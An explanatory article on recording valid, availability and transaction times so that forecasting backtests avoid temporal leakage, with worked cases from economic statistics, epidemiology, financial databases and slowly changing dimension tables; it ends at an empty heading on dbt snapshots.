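# Recording what was known when: data provenance and point-in-time history in forecasting pipelines

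## Why a value needs more than one date

Point-in-time data management means keeping two dates for every value: the date it describes and the date people could first have known it. Forecasters need both because they test their methods mainly on past data. They take the data up to some earlier day, run the model as if that day were today, and compare its forecast with what happened next. But most databases overwrite an old value when a new one arrives. A test on such a database can therefore give the model figures that nobody had on that day, so it doesn't measure how accurate the model would have been at the time. Economists have studied this problem in official statistics since the 1950s, and it also occurs in epidemiology, finance, electricity trading and forecasting with language models.

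During the COVID-19 pandemic, Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the daily share of outpatient doctors' visits in each US state that were mainly about COVID-like symptoms. On 7 May 2020, its estimate for Pennsylvania on 1 May was 2.58%. The estimate was 3.28% a day later and had reached 3.66% by 15 May and 5.97% by 4 July. It more than doubled in under two months because records of visits made on 1 May kept arriving.

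Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model would have forecast Pennsylvania's outbreak if run on 7 May 2020. For 1 May, she can use only the figure available at the time, 2.58%. If she downloads the series without specifying a version, Delphi's data service returns the newest one, and her model starts from a level 2.3 times as high.

Her exercise is a *backtest*, a test that replays past forecast dates and scores the forecasts on known outcomes. The *forecast date* is the date when someone makes a forecast or, in a backtest, pretends to make it. She needs the right *vintage*, the whole data set as it stood on one date. The term comes from economics. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) assembled quarterly vintages of the main US statistics going back to November 1965. Their vintage for 15 August 1968 holds series from the first quarter of 1947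 to the second quarter of 1968, with the numbers a reader would have found in the official publications that day.

By default, she gets *finalised data*, the latest values after all revisions so far. A *revision* is any change to an already published value. Finalised values can still change, even years later. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported January 1990 unemployment as 5.3%, on 2 February 1990. According to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the bureau changed it to 5.4% on 8 March 1996.

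*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that a model should not have. *Temporal leakage* is leakage of information from after the forecast date, and *look-ahead bias* is the error it causes in a measured result. The last two terms are worth distinguishing, though many writers treat them as synonyms, because temporal leakage can occur without making a forecast look any better.

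### Valid time, availability time and transaction time

Delphi attaches two dates to each observation. Its *Date Coding and Revisions* defines the "time value" as the day the events happened and the "issue" as the day Delphi made the estimate available. A forecasting system that copies data from someone else needs a third date.

*Valid time* is the date or period in the world that a value describes. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines it as the time when a fact is true in the reality that the database models. *Transaction time* is the period during which a particular database held a value as its current record. The software generates transaction times, whereas valid times usually come from the user. Transaction time cannot extend into the future, and nobody can change it afterwards. *Availability time* is when a forecaster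 could first have obtained the value, usually when it was published.

All three dates differ for US economic growth in the third quarter of 2026. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gave an annual rate of 3.4% at 8:30 in the morning on Thursday 29 October. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%, mainly because the agency had revised investment and consumer spending upwards. A firm whose staff load new GDP figures on the Monday after each release would have loaded the first figure on 2 November.

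| Growth rate | Valid time | Availability time | Transaction time in the firm's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | July–September 2026 | 29 October 2026, 8:30 a.m. | 2 November to 30 November 2026 |
| 4.3% | July–September 2026 | 25 November 2026, 8:30 a.m. | from 30 November 2026 |

On Friday 27 November, BEA's website showed that the economy had grown at 4.3%, but the firm's model was still using 3.4%. The right figure for a backtest of that day depends on the backtest's purpose. A backtest that measures how well a method could have done with promptly updated data selects values by availability time and uses 4.3%. One that reproduces the forecast the firm's system actually made selects them by transaction time and uses 3.4%.

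The gap between publication time and transaction time is much larger when a firm loads decades of history into a new table in one afternoon. Every row then has a transaction time that begins that afternoon, so a search for what the database held in 2015 finds nothing, even though the figures had been public for years. The two times are nearly the same in the publisher's own archive. Delphi enters an estimate and releases it to users at about the same time, so one issue date can record both. This is probably why some authors use "transaction time" for what outsiders see as publication.

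Assuming a fixed delay instead of recording availability times can let figures into a backtest before they were published. The advance estimate of GDP for the third quarter of 2026 came out 29 days after the quarter ended, but applying that delay to the third quarter of 2025 would admit the figure nearly eight weeks too early. After a government shutdown, BEA (2025) cancelled the October estimate and set 23 December as the date of the first figure. Looking up the true dates long afterwards is also slow. Croushore and Stark spent eight years collecting their data, partly because the publications that described revisions did not always state when the revised numbers had come out.

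### The information set on a forecast date

The rule on which an honest backtest rests is short: a forecast made at time t may depend only on values whose availability time is at or before t. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, states it for trading systems in nearly these terms. To write it down, let each record r consist of a value x(r), a valid time v(r) and an availability time a(r). The information set at t is then

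I(t) = { r : a(r) ≤ t }

and a forecast made at t has to be a function of I(t) and nothing else.

This set can only grow, because a revision adds a record and removes none. On 25 November, I(t) therefore contains both the 3.4% and the 4.3%. To get one number per quarter, a forecaster takes the record in I(t) with the latest availability time for each valid time. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a paper on backtests of language models, also treats public knowledge as a set that never shrinks. A claim in a model's reasoning leaks if the public could first have known it only after the forecast date.

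A forecast can depend on more than the numbers in the input table. Fonseca's examples of leaks include a scaling step fitted on the whole sample and a list of companies drawn up from the firms that survived. His definition amounts to requiring that the forecast made at t stay the same when the system is rerun with any changes to the values that became available after t. The availability time of a computed value, such as an average, is therefore the latest of its inputs' availability times a₁ to aₙ, whatever date someone writes on the result.

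Many pipelines filter on valid time instead, that is, on the set

V(t) = { r : v(r) ≤ t }

which looks reasonable, since it keeps out everything that describes the future. Take the Pennsylvania estimate with t = 7 May. Its valid time is 1 May, so every version of it is in V(t), including the 5.97% that Delphi published in July. A database that keeps only the newest version will return exactly that one. With GDP the filter also fails in another way. On 1 October 2026 the third quarter was over, so both growth rates belong to V(t), yet there was no official figure at all for another four weeks.

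The filter also excludes values that a forecaster is allowed to use. A weather forecast for tomorrow has a valid time after t but an availability time before t, so the filter drops it even though it is useful to an electricity trader. V(t) therefore contains some records that are not in I(t) and omits some that are.

Software often makes it easiest to filter on valid time alone. *Forecast-Time Information*, part of the documentation for the economic forecasting package macroforecast, correctly distinguishes the version of the data from the delay in publishing them. By default, though, the package uses final revised data, ignores the delay and excludes only predictors from the target date itself, which comes close to filtering on valid time alone. FRED's *Real-Time Periods* explains how to request data as they were known on an earlier date, but the default date is today. Both defaults are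 fine for charting the latest figures, but in a backtest they let in revisions made after the forecast date.

In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) measured how often a plausible date filter goes wrong for British electricity auctions, using the timestamps of 128,656 forecast runs from ten weather-model configurations. A commercial vendor turns each run of a weather model into forecasts of wind power, solar power and demand, and labels them with the time the weather model started. This label is neither a valid time nor an availability time, and the forecasts reach customers about three to seven hours after it. Alfalah tested the obvious query, which selects the latest run labelled with a time before the auction closes, on two daily auctions. With six of the ten configurations, it picked a still-unpublished run on over 99% of days in at least one of the auctions.

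A check can easily miss the use of forecasts that had not yet been published. The vendor publishes forecasts from the 06:00 UTC run of GFS, the American global weather model, at about 09:33 UTC. The day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 British clock time, which is 09:50 UTC in winter but 08:50 UTC in summer, so the run is available in time only in winter. The query chose an unpublished run on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days, so someone who checked only January would have found almost nothing wrong.

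The same data show why times of day need to be recorded as well as dates. A forecast made at eight in the morning on 25 November 2026 may use a growth rate of 3.4%, and one made at nine may use 4.3%. If only dates were recorded, the "at or before" rule would allow both forecasts to use the later figure. Traders also need a few minutes to process a forecast and place an order, so Alfalah moves the cut-off from t to t − Δ. For ICON, the German weather model, a five-minute margin before the summer day-ahead auction excludes the newest run, and the previous run is six hours older.

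In this archive, leakage did not always produce look-ahead bias. Alfalah compared the forecasts that the naive query selects with those whose values were already final when the auction closed. Depending on the variable, weather model, auction and season, the naively selected forecasts looked from 9% less accurate to 24% more accurate. ICON's wind forecasts at the day-ahead auction showed no gain, although the two methods chose different runs on nearly every summer day. The accuracy of demand forecasts followed an odd daily cycle, in which the 06:00 run was the most accurate and the midnight run the least, so which run the query picked could matter more than how fresh it was. Alfalah did not measure how these input errors affect a price model trained on the forecasts, and a reader cannot assume that every leak makes the final result look better.

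In another case, the scores did fall once the leak was removed. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, audited four data sets from a benchmark for forecasting on changing networks, where a typical task is to predict how a user's listening will divide among music genres. Models may use past answers as inputs. According to the documentation, each answer summarises the week after its timestamp. Wang and colleagues matched the answers against the underlying events and found that, in three of the data sets, each answer actually summarises a single day, about five days after the timestamp. The evaluation program nevertheless gave models each answer right after its timestamp.

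Filtering on the timestamp would not have helped, because the timestamp itself was too early. Wang and colleagues instead held each answer back until the end of the period it summarises, the earliest anyone could have computed it. In live use, publication might add a further delay. Scores measured how well a model ranks the top ten candidates. With the answers held back, methods that relied on past answers lost between 3% and 17% of their score, while methods that used only the stream of events were essentially unaffected. The ranking of methods also changed. On the music data, past answers had looked like better inputs than the raw events, but they were worse once the leak was removed.

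Dates determine which values a forecast was allowed to use, but identifying the values it did use requires *provenance*, the record of where a value or forecast came from and the steps that produced it. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), an introduction to the web standard for such records, includes the people involved as well as the data and activities. Provenance alone does not prevent leakage because, as Fonseca notes, it has no condition on time. Even a forecast that leaks can have a complete record. Combined with dated values, provenance identifies which versions went into a particular forecast and how they were processed, so that someone else can rebuild the same inputs.

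## How published values change afterwards

Published values change when reports arrive late, someone corrects a mistake, or an agency replaces a survey estimate with a fuller count or redefines what it measures. Commercial vendors also delete old records and recalculate old scores, sometimes without telling their customers. Some changes reach back a few weeks and others several decades, and forecasters can predict only some of them.

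### Late replies and fuller counts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its payroll figures on a regular timetable. Every month it surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies on how many people they employ, and it publishes a first estimate before many of them have answered. According to the Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026), the response rate is a little over 55% at the first estimate, about 91% at the second and over 93% at the third.

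Late survey responses, corrections and recalculated seasonal factors can together change the sign of a published figure. Semiotic's *The Jobs Report Has a Second Draft* follows the estimate for June 2025 through three vintages: a gain of 147,000 jobs on 3 July 2025, a loss of 13,000 on 5 September and a loss of 20,000 on 6 March 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026) reported that in the latest round of revisions, on 4 December 2026, the bureau cut September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000.

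Once a year, the bureau also makes a *benchmark revision*. It replaces its survey estimate for March with a nearly complete count of jobs, which comes mostly from employers' unemployment-insurance tax records. This removes sampling error, as well as errors from the model the bureau uses to estimate jobs at firms that have just opened or closed, which the survey is slow to pick up.

The benchmark correction for March 2025 was unusually large. In September of that year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated it at −911,000 jobs. The final correction, in the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), was −862,000, or −898,000 after seasonal adjustment. That is about 0.5% of all payroll jobs, compared with an average absolute correction of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The same release lowered reported job growth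 during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, a cut of more than two thirds.

The next benchmark looks much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), released on 28 August, gives −79,000 for March 2026, and the final figure is due in February 2027. Economists at the Cleveland Fed also tested for a change in the pattern of revisions to monthly job growth at any time since 1965 and found none. They consider the 2025 benchmark only just outside the ±0.5% range that the bureau seems to treat as normal.

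The count replaces the estimate for a single month, so the bureau has to decide what to do with the months in between. It assumes that the error built up steadily. If D is the correction for March, the k-th month after the previous March receives

k × D / 12

so April of the previous year gets one twelfth of the correction and February gets eleven twelfths. With D = −862,000, this takes about 72,000 jobs off the growth of every month from April 2024 to March 2025, before seasonal adjustment. The corrected monthly figures therefore rest partly on an assumption about when the error arose. For the nine months after March, the bureau applies the growth rates it had already measured to the new level, with updated forecasts for new and closing firms. In total, 21 months of unadjusted data change, and new seasonal factors alter five years of the adjusted series.

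A collection of payroll vintages can miss part of what forecasters knew during this process. On 9 September 2025, the bureau announced a preliminary estimate that the March level was about 911,000 too high. But it does not put preliminary benchmarks into its official series, so the old levels stayed there until 11 February 2026. A backtest for November 2025 that uses only the vintage of that date therefore leaves out information that forecasters had. To include it, a pipeline has to store the announcement as a separate record with its own availability time.

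### Corrected errors and new definitions

Corrections can go back much further than revisions for late replies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) lists several from recent years. With its 2019 benchmark, the bureau found it had been counting 16,000 railway jobs twice and removed them from its figures back to January 1990. A year earlier, it had moved about 336,000 jobs from a category for wholesale agents and brokers to other industries, mostly back to 1990. This made little difference to total employment but changed almost three decades of employment figures for wholesale trade.

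Croushore and Stark (2002), in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?*, call a revision *information-based* when the agency has obtained more source data and *structural* when it has changed its definitions or method of calculation. Agencies often publish both kinds on the same day, which makes them hard to separate.

Structural revisions can change the economic history of a whole decade. In their 2001 paper, Croushore and Stark compared vintages taken just before each major overhaul of the US national accounts. These are their figures for the average annual growth of real business investment, in per cent:

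| Five years to the end of | 1975 vintage | 1980 vintage | 1985 vintage | 1991 vintage | 1995 vintage | 1999 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 1974 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 1984 | – | – | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1989 | – | – | – | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1994 | – | – | – | – | 5.7 | 2.7 |

The differences between vintages are still large after averaging over five years, which smooths out most of the errors in single quarters. Investment in the early 1990s grew by 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage and by 2.7% in the 1999 vintage, mainly because BEA changed its method in 1996. Until then, it valued the goods of every year at the prices of one base year, most recently 1987. Computers were getting cheaper fast, so counting a computer bought in 1994 at its much higher 1987 price exaggerated the growth of investment. BEA switched to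 *chain weighting*, which uses prices from neighbouring years and keeps updating them. Growth in total output over the same five years changed less, from 2.3% to 1.9% a year.

A series can also keep its label while its definition changes. The headline measure of US output was gross national product (GNP) until the end of 1991, and has been gross domestic product (GDP) since. GNP counts what Americans produce anywhere in the world, while GDP counts what anyone produces in the United States. Croushore and Stark's "real output" series uses whichever measure was the headline at the time, so its 1991 and 1995 vintages differ partly because the earlier one measures GNP and the later one GDP.

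The newest vintage is not always the most accurate. Under the old method, growth rates were less reliable for years further from the base year, and each new base year was further from the earlier decades. Croushore and Stark point out in the 2002 paper that a vintage from the 1980s might have been better for studying the 1970s than one from the early 1990s.

### News and noise

*News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) sets out two extreme answers to whether a revision could have been predicted from the provisional estimate alone. Let P be the provisional estimate and F the later, revised one, so that the revision is F − P.

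If revisions reduce *noise*, the provisional estimate is the revised value plus a measurement error u:

P = F + u, where u is uncorrelated with F.

If revisions contain *news*, the provisional estimate is already the best forecast that the agency could make from the data it had. The revised value then differs from it by some new information w:

F = P + w, where w is uncorrelated with P and with everything else known when P appeared.

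Only noise revisions are predictable from the provisional estimate. With noise, F − P equals −u, and its covariance with P is −Var(u), which is negative. High first estimates therefore tend to come down and low ones to go up. The expected revision is

−(Var(u) / Var(P)) × (P − average of P).

If measurement error makes up a fifth of the variance of first estimates, a first estimate of growth that is five points above average should be revised down by about one point on average. If revisions are news, meaning they reflect only information that was unavailable at first publication, they are uncorrelated with the first estimate, and the best forecast of the revised value is the figure already published.

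The two cases also differ in which series varies more. The early series varies more than the revised one if it is noisy, because Var(P) = Var(F) + Var(u), and less if it consists of good forecasts, because Var(F) = Var(P) + Var(w).

Mankiw and Shapiro applied both tests to US GNP growth in 29 quarters, from the end of 1975 to the end of 1982. Each quarter had five successive estimates, the first made about 15 days before the quarter ended and the last dating from February 1985. The revisions were so large that when the estimate made 15 days after the quarter showed no real growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would exceed 2% at an annual rate. But the revisions looked like news. The standard deviation of nominal growth rose from about 4 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 5.7 in the final ones, and the revisions showed no significant correlation with earlier estimates.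 Interest rates and stock returns did not help predict them either.

The one exception was the revision between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter. It was partly predictable, though so small that Mankiw and Shapiro thought the predictability might be a statistical accident. They also warned that 29 quarters give the tests little power. They used series that BEA had kept on constant definitions, so their result does not cover changes such as the move to chain weighting.

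Results from longer samples were more mixed. When Croushore and Stark repeated the tests in 2002 with more variables, growth rates for all of them varied more in the data a year after the first release than in the first release itself, which points to news. In later revisions, the standard deviation of real consumption growth fell, as it would if BEA were removing noise, while that of nominal output growth kept rising. A series can therefore switch from one kind of revision to the other as it ages.

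The benchmark revisions to payrolls seem to be partly predictable. For each year from 2010 to 2025, the Cleveland Fed economists tested whether earlier benchmark revisions contained information about the newly released payroll figures, after allowing for unemployment and for payroll data already published. The earlier revisions did so in every year, though the evidence was weaker in recent years. The test does not measure how much using this information would improve a forecast. Benchmark revisions since 1980 have changed monthly job growth by less than 5,000 on average, but half were outside a range from about −59,000 to +57,000, so correcting for the average alone would achieve very little.

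Pinheiro and Quinlan (2025) found some evidence that monthly payroll revisions follow one another in the same direction more often around turning points in the economy. They also found many large revisions with no recession after them, so a run of downward revisions is not by itself a reliable sign of recession.

### Backfill and corrections in health data

In epidemiology, published values change mostly because reports of past events keep arriving, which is called *backfill*. CMU Delphi has published revision statistics for the doctors' visits series from the Pennsylvania example, covering California, Florida, New York and Texas from June 2020 to November 2021. About 6% of the daily values first appeared in late batches, and the statistics below exclude them.

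Delphi revised all 1,840 remaining values, on average about 57 times each. The first version usually came out three days after the date it described. Values took a median of five days to come within 20% of their latest version and stay there, with a mean of 8.9 days and a maximum of 67. Smaller changes usually continued until about the 73rd day. For more than 96% of the values, the highest and lowest versions differed by at least 10%.

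When backfill is regular, a forecaster can discard the newest few days, or learn from old vintages how much a three-day-old value usually changes and adjust for it. The adjustment has to allow for place and season. California's values took 11.3 days on average to settle within 20%, and New York's took 6.6. Early versions were far too low in Florida near the end of 2021, but had tended to be too high at the beginning of that year. The series is a percentage of all visits, so late records can raise or lower it, depending on how many of them concern COVID-like symptoms.

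Counts of confirmed cases tend to change less often and less predictably than estimates from doctors' visits. CMU Delphi compares these estimates with case rates compiled at Johns Hopkins University. California's case rate for 1 June 2020 was available on 2 June, at 6.63 per 100,000 people, and was the same in each version listed up to 9 June. The estimate from doctors' visits for the same day first appeared on 6 June and changed on 8 and 9 June.

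The difference comes from how the two series assign dates. A count by date of report adds a late case to the total for the day it arrives, so late cases don't change the values for earlier days. Those values change when a health department removes duplicates, decides to count probable cases, or moves a backlog to the dates on which people fell ill. Such a correction may raise or lower weeks of values at once. One correction gives little indication of when the next will come or how large it will be, so a model trained to correct for backfill has no regular pattern to learn.

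### Analysts' recommendations that disappeared

Official agencies generally announce their revisions, but commercial vendors have not always done so. The best-documented case is I/B/E/S, a database of the recommendations that brokers' analysts make on US shares. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston compared seven downloads of the database's full history, made between 2000 and 2007. They matched records by broker, company and date over the period that each pair of consecutive downloads had in common. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records differed from one download to the next. The highest rate was for the 2004 download, in which 97,582 of the 450,225 records had changed by 2005.

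There were four kinds of change, and the vendor, Thomson Financial, later explained most of them:

| Change | Records, all comparisons | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 131,413 | Clerks overwrote entries in a lookup table; Thomson removed records that it had included by mistake |
| Addition | 74,214 | Clerks restored the lost entries; Thomson included the records it later removed |
| Loss of the analyst's name | 23,838 | Thomson reorganised its list of which analyst covered which company |
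| Altered recommendation | 15,828 | Brokers asked Thomson to restate old advice on a new rating scale |

The lookup table converted each broker's own wording into a five-point scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". When a broker changed its wording, for example from "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might type the new phrase over the old one in the table. The next time Thomson produced the history for customers, the software could no longer translate the older recommendations and left them out. In September 2001, all 1,716 of one broker's "market perform" recommendations vanished this way. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without notifying subscribers, but found the cause only in 2007, through the researchers' enquiries. The original wording had stayed in the database throughout, so someone who archived the raw records without the lookup table could not have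 reconstructed what customers received.

Ljungqvist and colleagues compared the earlier downloads with a more accurate history. To build it, they started from the 2007 download, in which Thomson had repaired the errors, and reversed the changes that brokers had requested, because a restated rating is not the advice investors saw at the time. Between 10% and 30% of the records in the earlier downloads differed from this adjusted version.

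The changes also affected results, because the 2004 download understated how much analysts moved prices. Over the three days centred on an upgrade, shares returned an average of 2.30% in the 2004 download and 3.02% in the adjusted 2007 data. Around downgrades, they returned an average of −3.79% and −4.72%, respectively.

Other tests had errors in the opposite direction. Buying the shares whose average recommendation had improved most, and betting against those whose average had worsened most, was profitable before 2001 in every download tested. But the 2003, 2004 and 2005 downloads overstated the profit by 7% to 8%. The researchers also measured whether analysts who had picked shares well continued to do so. The 2001 download overstated this persistence by 15% and the 2002 download by about 20%.

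The clerical errors did not average out, because the affected records were not a random sample. For example, recommendations at least one notch away from the consensus were over-represented among the changes in every download. Even so, the conclusions of the three tests generally kept their direction, while the size of the effects and sometimes their statistical significance varied. Ljungqvist and colleagues chose the tests because they were central to the field and did not search for the most fragile results, so other findings could have been affected more or less.

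They advise making a fresh download instead of reusing an old one, even though the field values old vintages. The 2004 download records what Thomson's database contained in 2004, not what investors knew in 1998, when they could see the recommendations that are missing from it. For a backtest of a trader in 1998, the repaired history is better, provided that the restated ratings are changed back. The 2004 download is the right one for finding out what a researcher would have concluded in 2004. In the previous section's terms, the question about the trader concerns availability time, and the question about the researcher concerns transaction time.

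### Scores recalculated under a new method

A later study found a result that appeared only after the vendor had rewritten its data. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) examined companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from Refinitiv, whose parent company had also owned I/B/E/S. They downloaded the scores in September 2018 and again in September 2020, for the same companies and years (2011 to 2017). The median overall score was 18% lower in the second download, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the companies in the top tenth were there in both versions.

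Refinitiv changed its method in April 2020 and applied the new one to old years as well. It began to weight each topic by its importance in the company's industry. It also began to give companies zero instead of half a point for yes-or-no questions on which they had published nothing.

Berg and colleagues then tested whether a company's combined environmental and social score predicted its share returns over the following year, controlling for size, debt and other characteristics. The 2018 data showed no relationship (coefficient 0.001, t-statistic 0.06). In the 2020 data the coefficient was 0.031 (t-statistic 2.43), and a score one standard deviation higher went with returns 0.94 percentage points higher a year. A fund manager who ran a backtest on the newer scores would have found a profitable strategy that nobody could have followed, because those scores did not exist when the investments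 would have been made.

Part of the explanation is that companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to gain when Refinitiv rewrote their environmental and social scores for that year. Berg and colleagues suggest that Refinitiv had a motive, because investors pay for ESG scores and prefer ones that predict returns. The pattern is consistent with that motive but does not establish intent. Refinitiv disclosed only an outline of its new method, and a rule that penalises companies for not reporting data could have favoured successful companies because they published more, even after the researchers allowed for company size.

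The 2018 download is also an imperfect record of what investors knew. Refinitiv's predecessor introduced the overall score used in the study only in 2017, so the values for the first years of the sample were already retrospective. The comparison shows that the rewriting changed the result, but it can't show exactly what an investor would have earned by following the scores on sale in a year such as 2013.

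Scores kept changing after the new method was in place. Between downloads on 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, most of them slightly, although the underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies. Berg and colleagues attribute most of this to the way Refinitiv combined the data. Some of the changes may come from the design of the scores, which rank companies against others in their industry or country, so a correction to one company can change the scores of others. The cause makes no difference to a user who needs to reproduce a result. Before the new method, only 85 of the 29,658 scores that the researchers could compare between September 2018 and February 2020 had stayed the same.

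In Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, a Refinitiv spokesperson called the claim that the company had acted secretly "patently false", pointing to a press release of 15 April 2020 and to client consultations that had begun in 2019. This is a fair answer about the change of method, which Berg and colleagues describe as announced. Their complaint about unannounced changes concerns the continual rewriting before and after that change, which the spokesperson's quoted remarks don't address.

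In March 2020, Refinitiv told users that it would stop changing ESG scores once they were more than about three years old, and in February 2021 it extended that period to five years. Berg and colleagues nevertheless found that scores going back to 2011 had changed between February and March 2021. Since 14 January 2021, Refinitiv has sold point-in-time ESG data as an additional subscription.

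## Slowly changing dimension tables

An investor can buy point-in-time scores from a vendor, but a company that forecasts its own sales has to keep the history of its customers and products itself. It usually does so in a *data warehouse*, a database that collects records from the company's other systems for analysis. Attributes such as a customer's address or market segment are often stored there in *slowly changing dimension tables*, which apply a fixed rule when an attribute changes. Ralph Kimball, a designer of data warehouses, introduced the idea in 1996, as his co-author Margy Ross recalls on DecisionWorks. Some of these rules destroy the history that a backtest needs.

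### Facts, dimensions and keys

Kimball's method separates measurements from their context. His consulting firm, Kimball Group, calls the numeric measurements *facts*. A *dimension* holds the context, such as who bought what, and where. In the usual layout, the *star schema*, each row of a central fact table refers to one row in each surrounding dimension table. *Systematic Change Management in Dimensional Data Warehousing* (Bliujute, Saltenis and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a chain of shops. One row of the chain's fact table records that store X sold 200 items of product Y on 28 April, while dimension tables hold the store's address and the product's title.

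New facts arrive every day, whereas attributes such as addresses and titles change rarely and unpredictably. A forecasting model may still depend on these attributes. If a demand model treats retail and wholesale customers differently, and the warehouse holds only today's classification, a backtest will apply that classification to orders from years ago.

Each row also needs a unique key. A *natural key* is the identifier that a company's everyday systems use, such as customer number C7. It stops being unique once the table holds several versions of C7, so the warehouse gives every row a *surrogate key*, a whole number with no meaning. Kimball Group adds that surrogate keys are useful because two source systems may number the same customers in incompatible ways. The natural key stays in the table as an ordinary column and links the versions of each customer.

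### Overwriting, adding a row and adding a column

Kimball's type 1 response is to overwrite the old value. In a Kimball Group (2008) article, he uses the example of his own entry in an employee table, where the home city changes from Santa Cruz to Boulder Creek. He considers overwriting appropriate if Santa Cruz was a mistake, although any report that groups employees by city will change and the warehouse must recompute any stored totals that use the column. He notes that most warehouses start with type 1 as the default. Many never move beyond it, which Rönnbäck and Regardt (2019), in *Temporal Dimensional Modeling*, attribute to worries about complexity and speed. A backtest that uses a type 1 column sees only finalised data.

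In Kimball's example, if he really moved house on 18 July 2008, the type 2 response is to add a row with the same natural key, a new surrogate key and the new city. Facts from before the move still refer to the old row. Kimball Group recommends at least three extra columns: a start date, an end date and a flag for the current row. The dates matter because the surrogate keys alone show only which version each fact belongs to. Bliujute and colleagues criticised the method in 1998 because, as they understood it, it did not store the date of the change.

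They also described a shop that starts selling yoghurt in paper packaging while it still has plastic pots on the shelf, so sales of both versions overlap. A type 2 table with start and end dates cannot represent this overlap, because it assumes that each product has one value at a time. The two kinds of packaging would have to be separate products.

Type 3 adds a column, so that one column holds the current category and another holds the alternative. Kimball Group suggests it when two classifications are both legitimate, such as when a stationery shop can file a marking pen under household goods or art supplies. A second change overwrites the earlier value unless the table gains another column, so type 3 is of little use for replaying a long history.

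Ross later gave numbers to several other designs:

| Type | What the warehouse does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the original value permanently, for example a customer's first credit score |
| 4 | Moves fast-changing attributes to a small separate table, to which facts refer directly |
| 5 | Adds to type 4 a link from each customer to the current row of the small table |
| 6 | Adds a column with the current value to a type 2 table and overwrites it in all of a customer's rows |
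| 7 | Gives each fact two keys, one for the version in force at the time and one for the current version |

Types 5, 6 and 7 let an analyst group old sales by either the old or the current description. This is useful for a sales report but risky in a backtest, because a query that uses the "current" column returns today's value for every past date. Mixing types within one table carries a similar risk. Kimball notes that when some columns follow type 1 and others type 2, a correction to a type 1 column must overwrite every version of the record. The row for March may then contain a value entered in June.

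Outside Kimball's own writing, "type 4" often refers instead to keeping current values in one table and old values in a separate *history table*. Vince Iacoboni recommends a similar split in Redgate's *Clarifying Data Warehouse Design with Historical Dimensions*, but his history table also contains the current version. He argues that adding type 2 history to an existing table changes what a row means, so old queries still run but return wrong answers. For example, a query that counts rows to find the number of customers would return the number of versions. With a separate history table, old queries still work.

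### How a type 2 update works

Suppose the nightly file from the sales system lists customer C7 as Wholesale, but the warehouse lists it as Retail. The procedure below follows SAS's *About Dimension Tables*, which documents a commercial loading program, and uses Kimball's rule for the dates.

1. The program looks for C7's natural key among the current rows. If it finds none, C7 is a new customer, and the program simply adds a row.
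2. If it finds one, it compares the columns whose history the warehouse keeps. To save time, the SAS program condenses them into a 32-character code and compares the codes. If they match, it goes on to the next customer.
3. If they differ, it closes the old row by filling in the end date and switching off the current-row flag.
4. It inserts a new row with the next free surrogate key. The start date equals the old row's end date, and the end date is a placeholder far in the future, such as 31 December 9999.
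5. When later orders from C7 arrive, the program that loads the fact table looks up the new surrogate key and writes it into them. Earlier orders keep the old key.

Because one row ends exactly when the next begins, the table needs a convention for that moment. The usual one is a *half-open interval*, which includes its start and excludes its end. A row is in force at time t if

row_start ≤ t < row_end

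so every moment from the first row onwards belongs to exactly one version. This query reads C7's segment on 5 March 2026:

```sql
SELECT segment
FROM   customer_dim
WHERE  customer_id = 'C7'
  AND  row_start <= DATE '2026-03-05'
  AND  row_end   >  DATE '2026-03-05';
```

SAS uses a different convention, in which the new row starts one second after the old one ends and both end points count. That works for times in whole seconds, but an order with a more precise timestamp can fall into the gap and match no row. Using SQL's BETWEEN, which includes both end points, on a table with half-open intervals causes the opposite problem. An order placed at the exact moment of a change matches two rows, so a join counts it twice.

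Some tables leave the end date of the current row empty instead of using a placeholder. SQL does not treat a comparison with an empty value as true, so the query above would silently omit every current row unless it had an extra condition to accept rows with no end date.

The end date is also redundant as long as each version has a successor. Rönnbäck and Regardt store only start dates. Their query discards versions that start after the chosen date and takes the newest remaining version for each key. The loading program therefore never has to go back and close a row. But a customer who leaves needs an explicit closing entry, or the last version stays in force indefinitely.

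### What dbt snapshots record between runs

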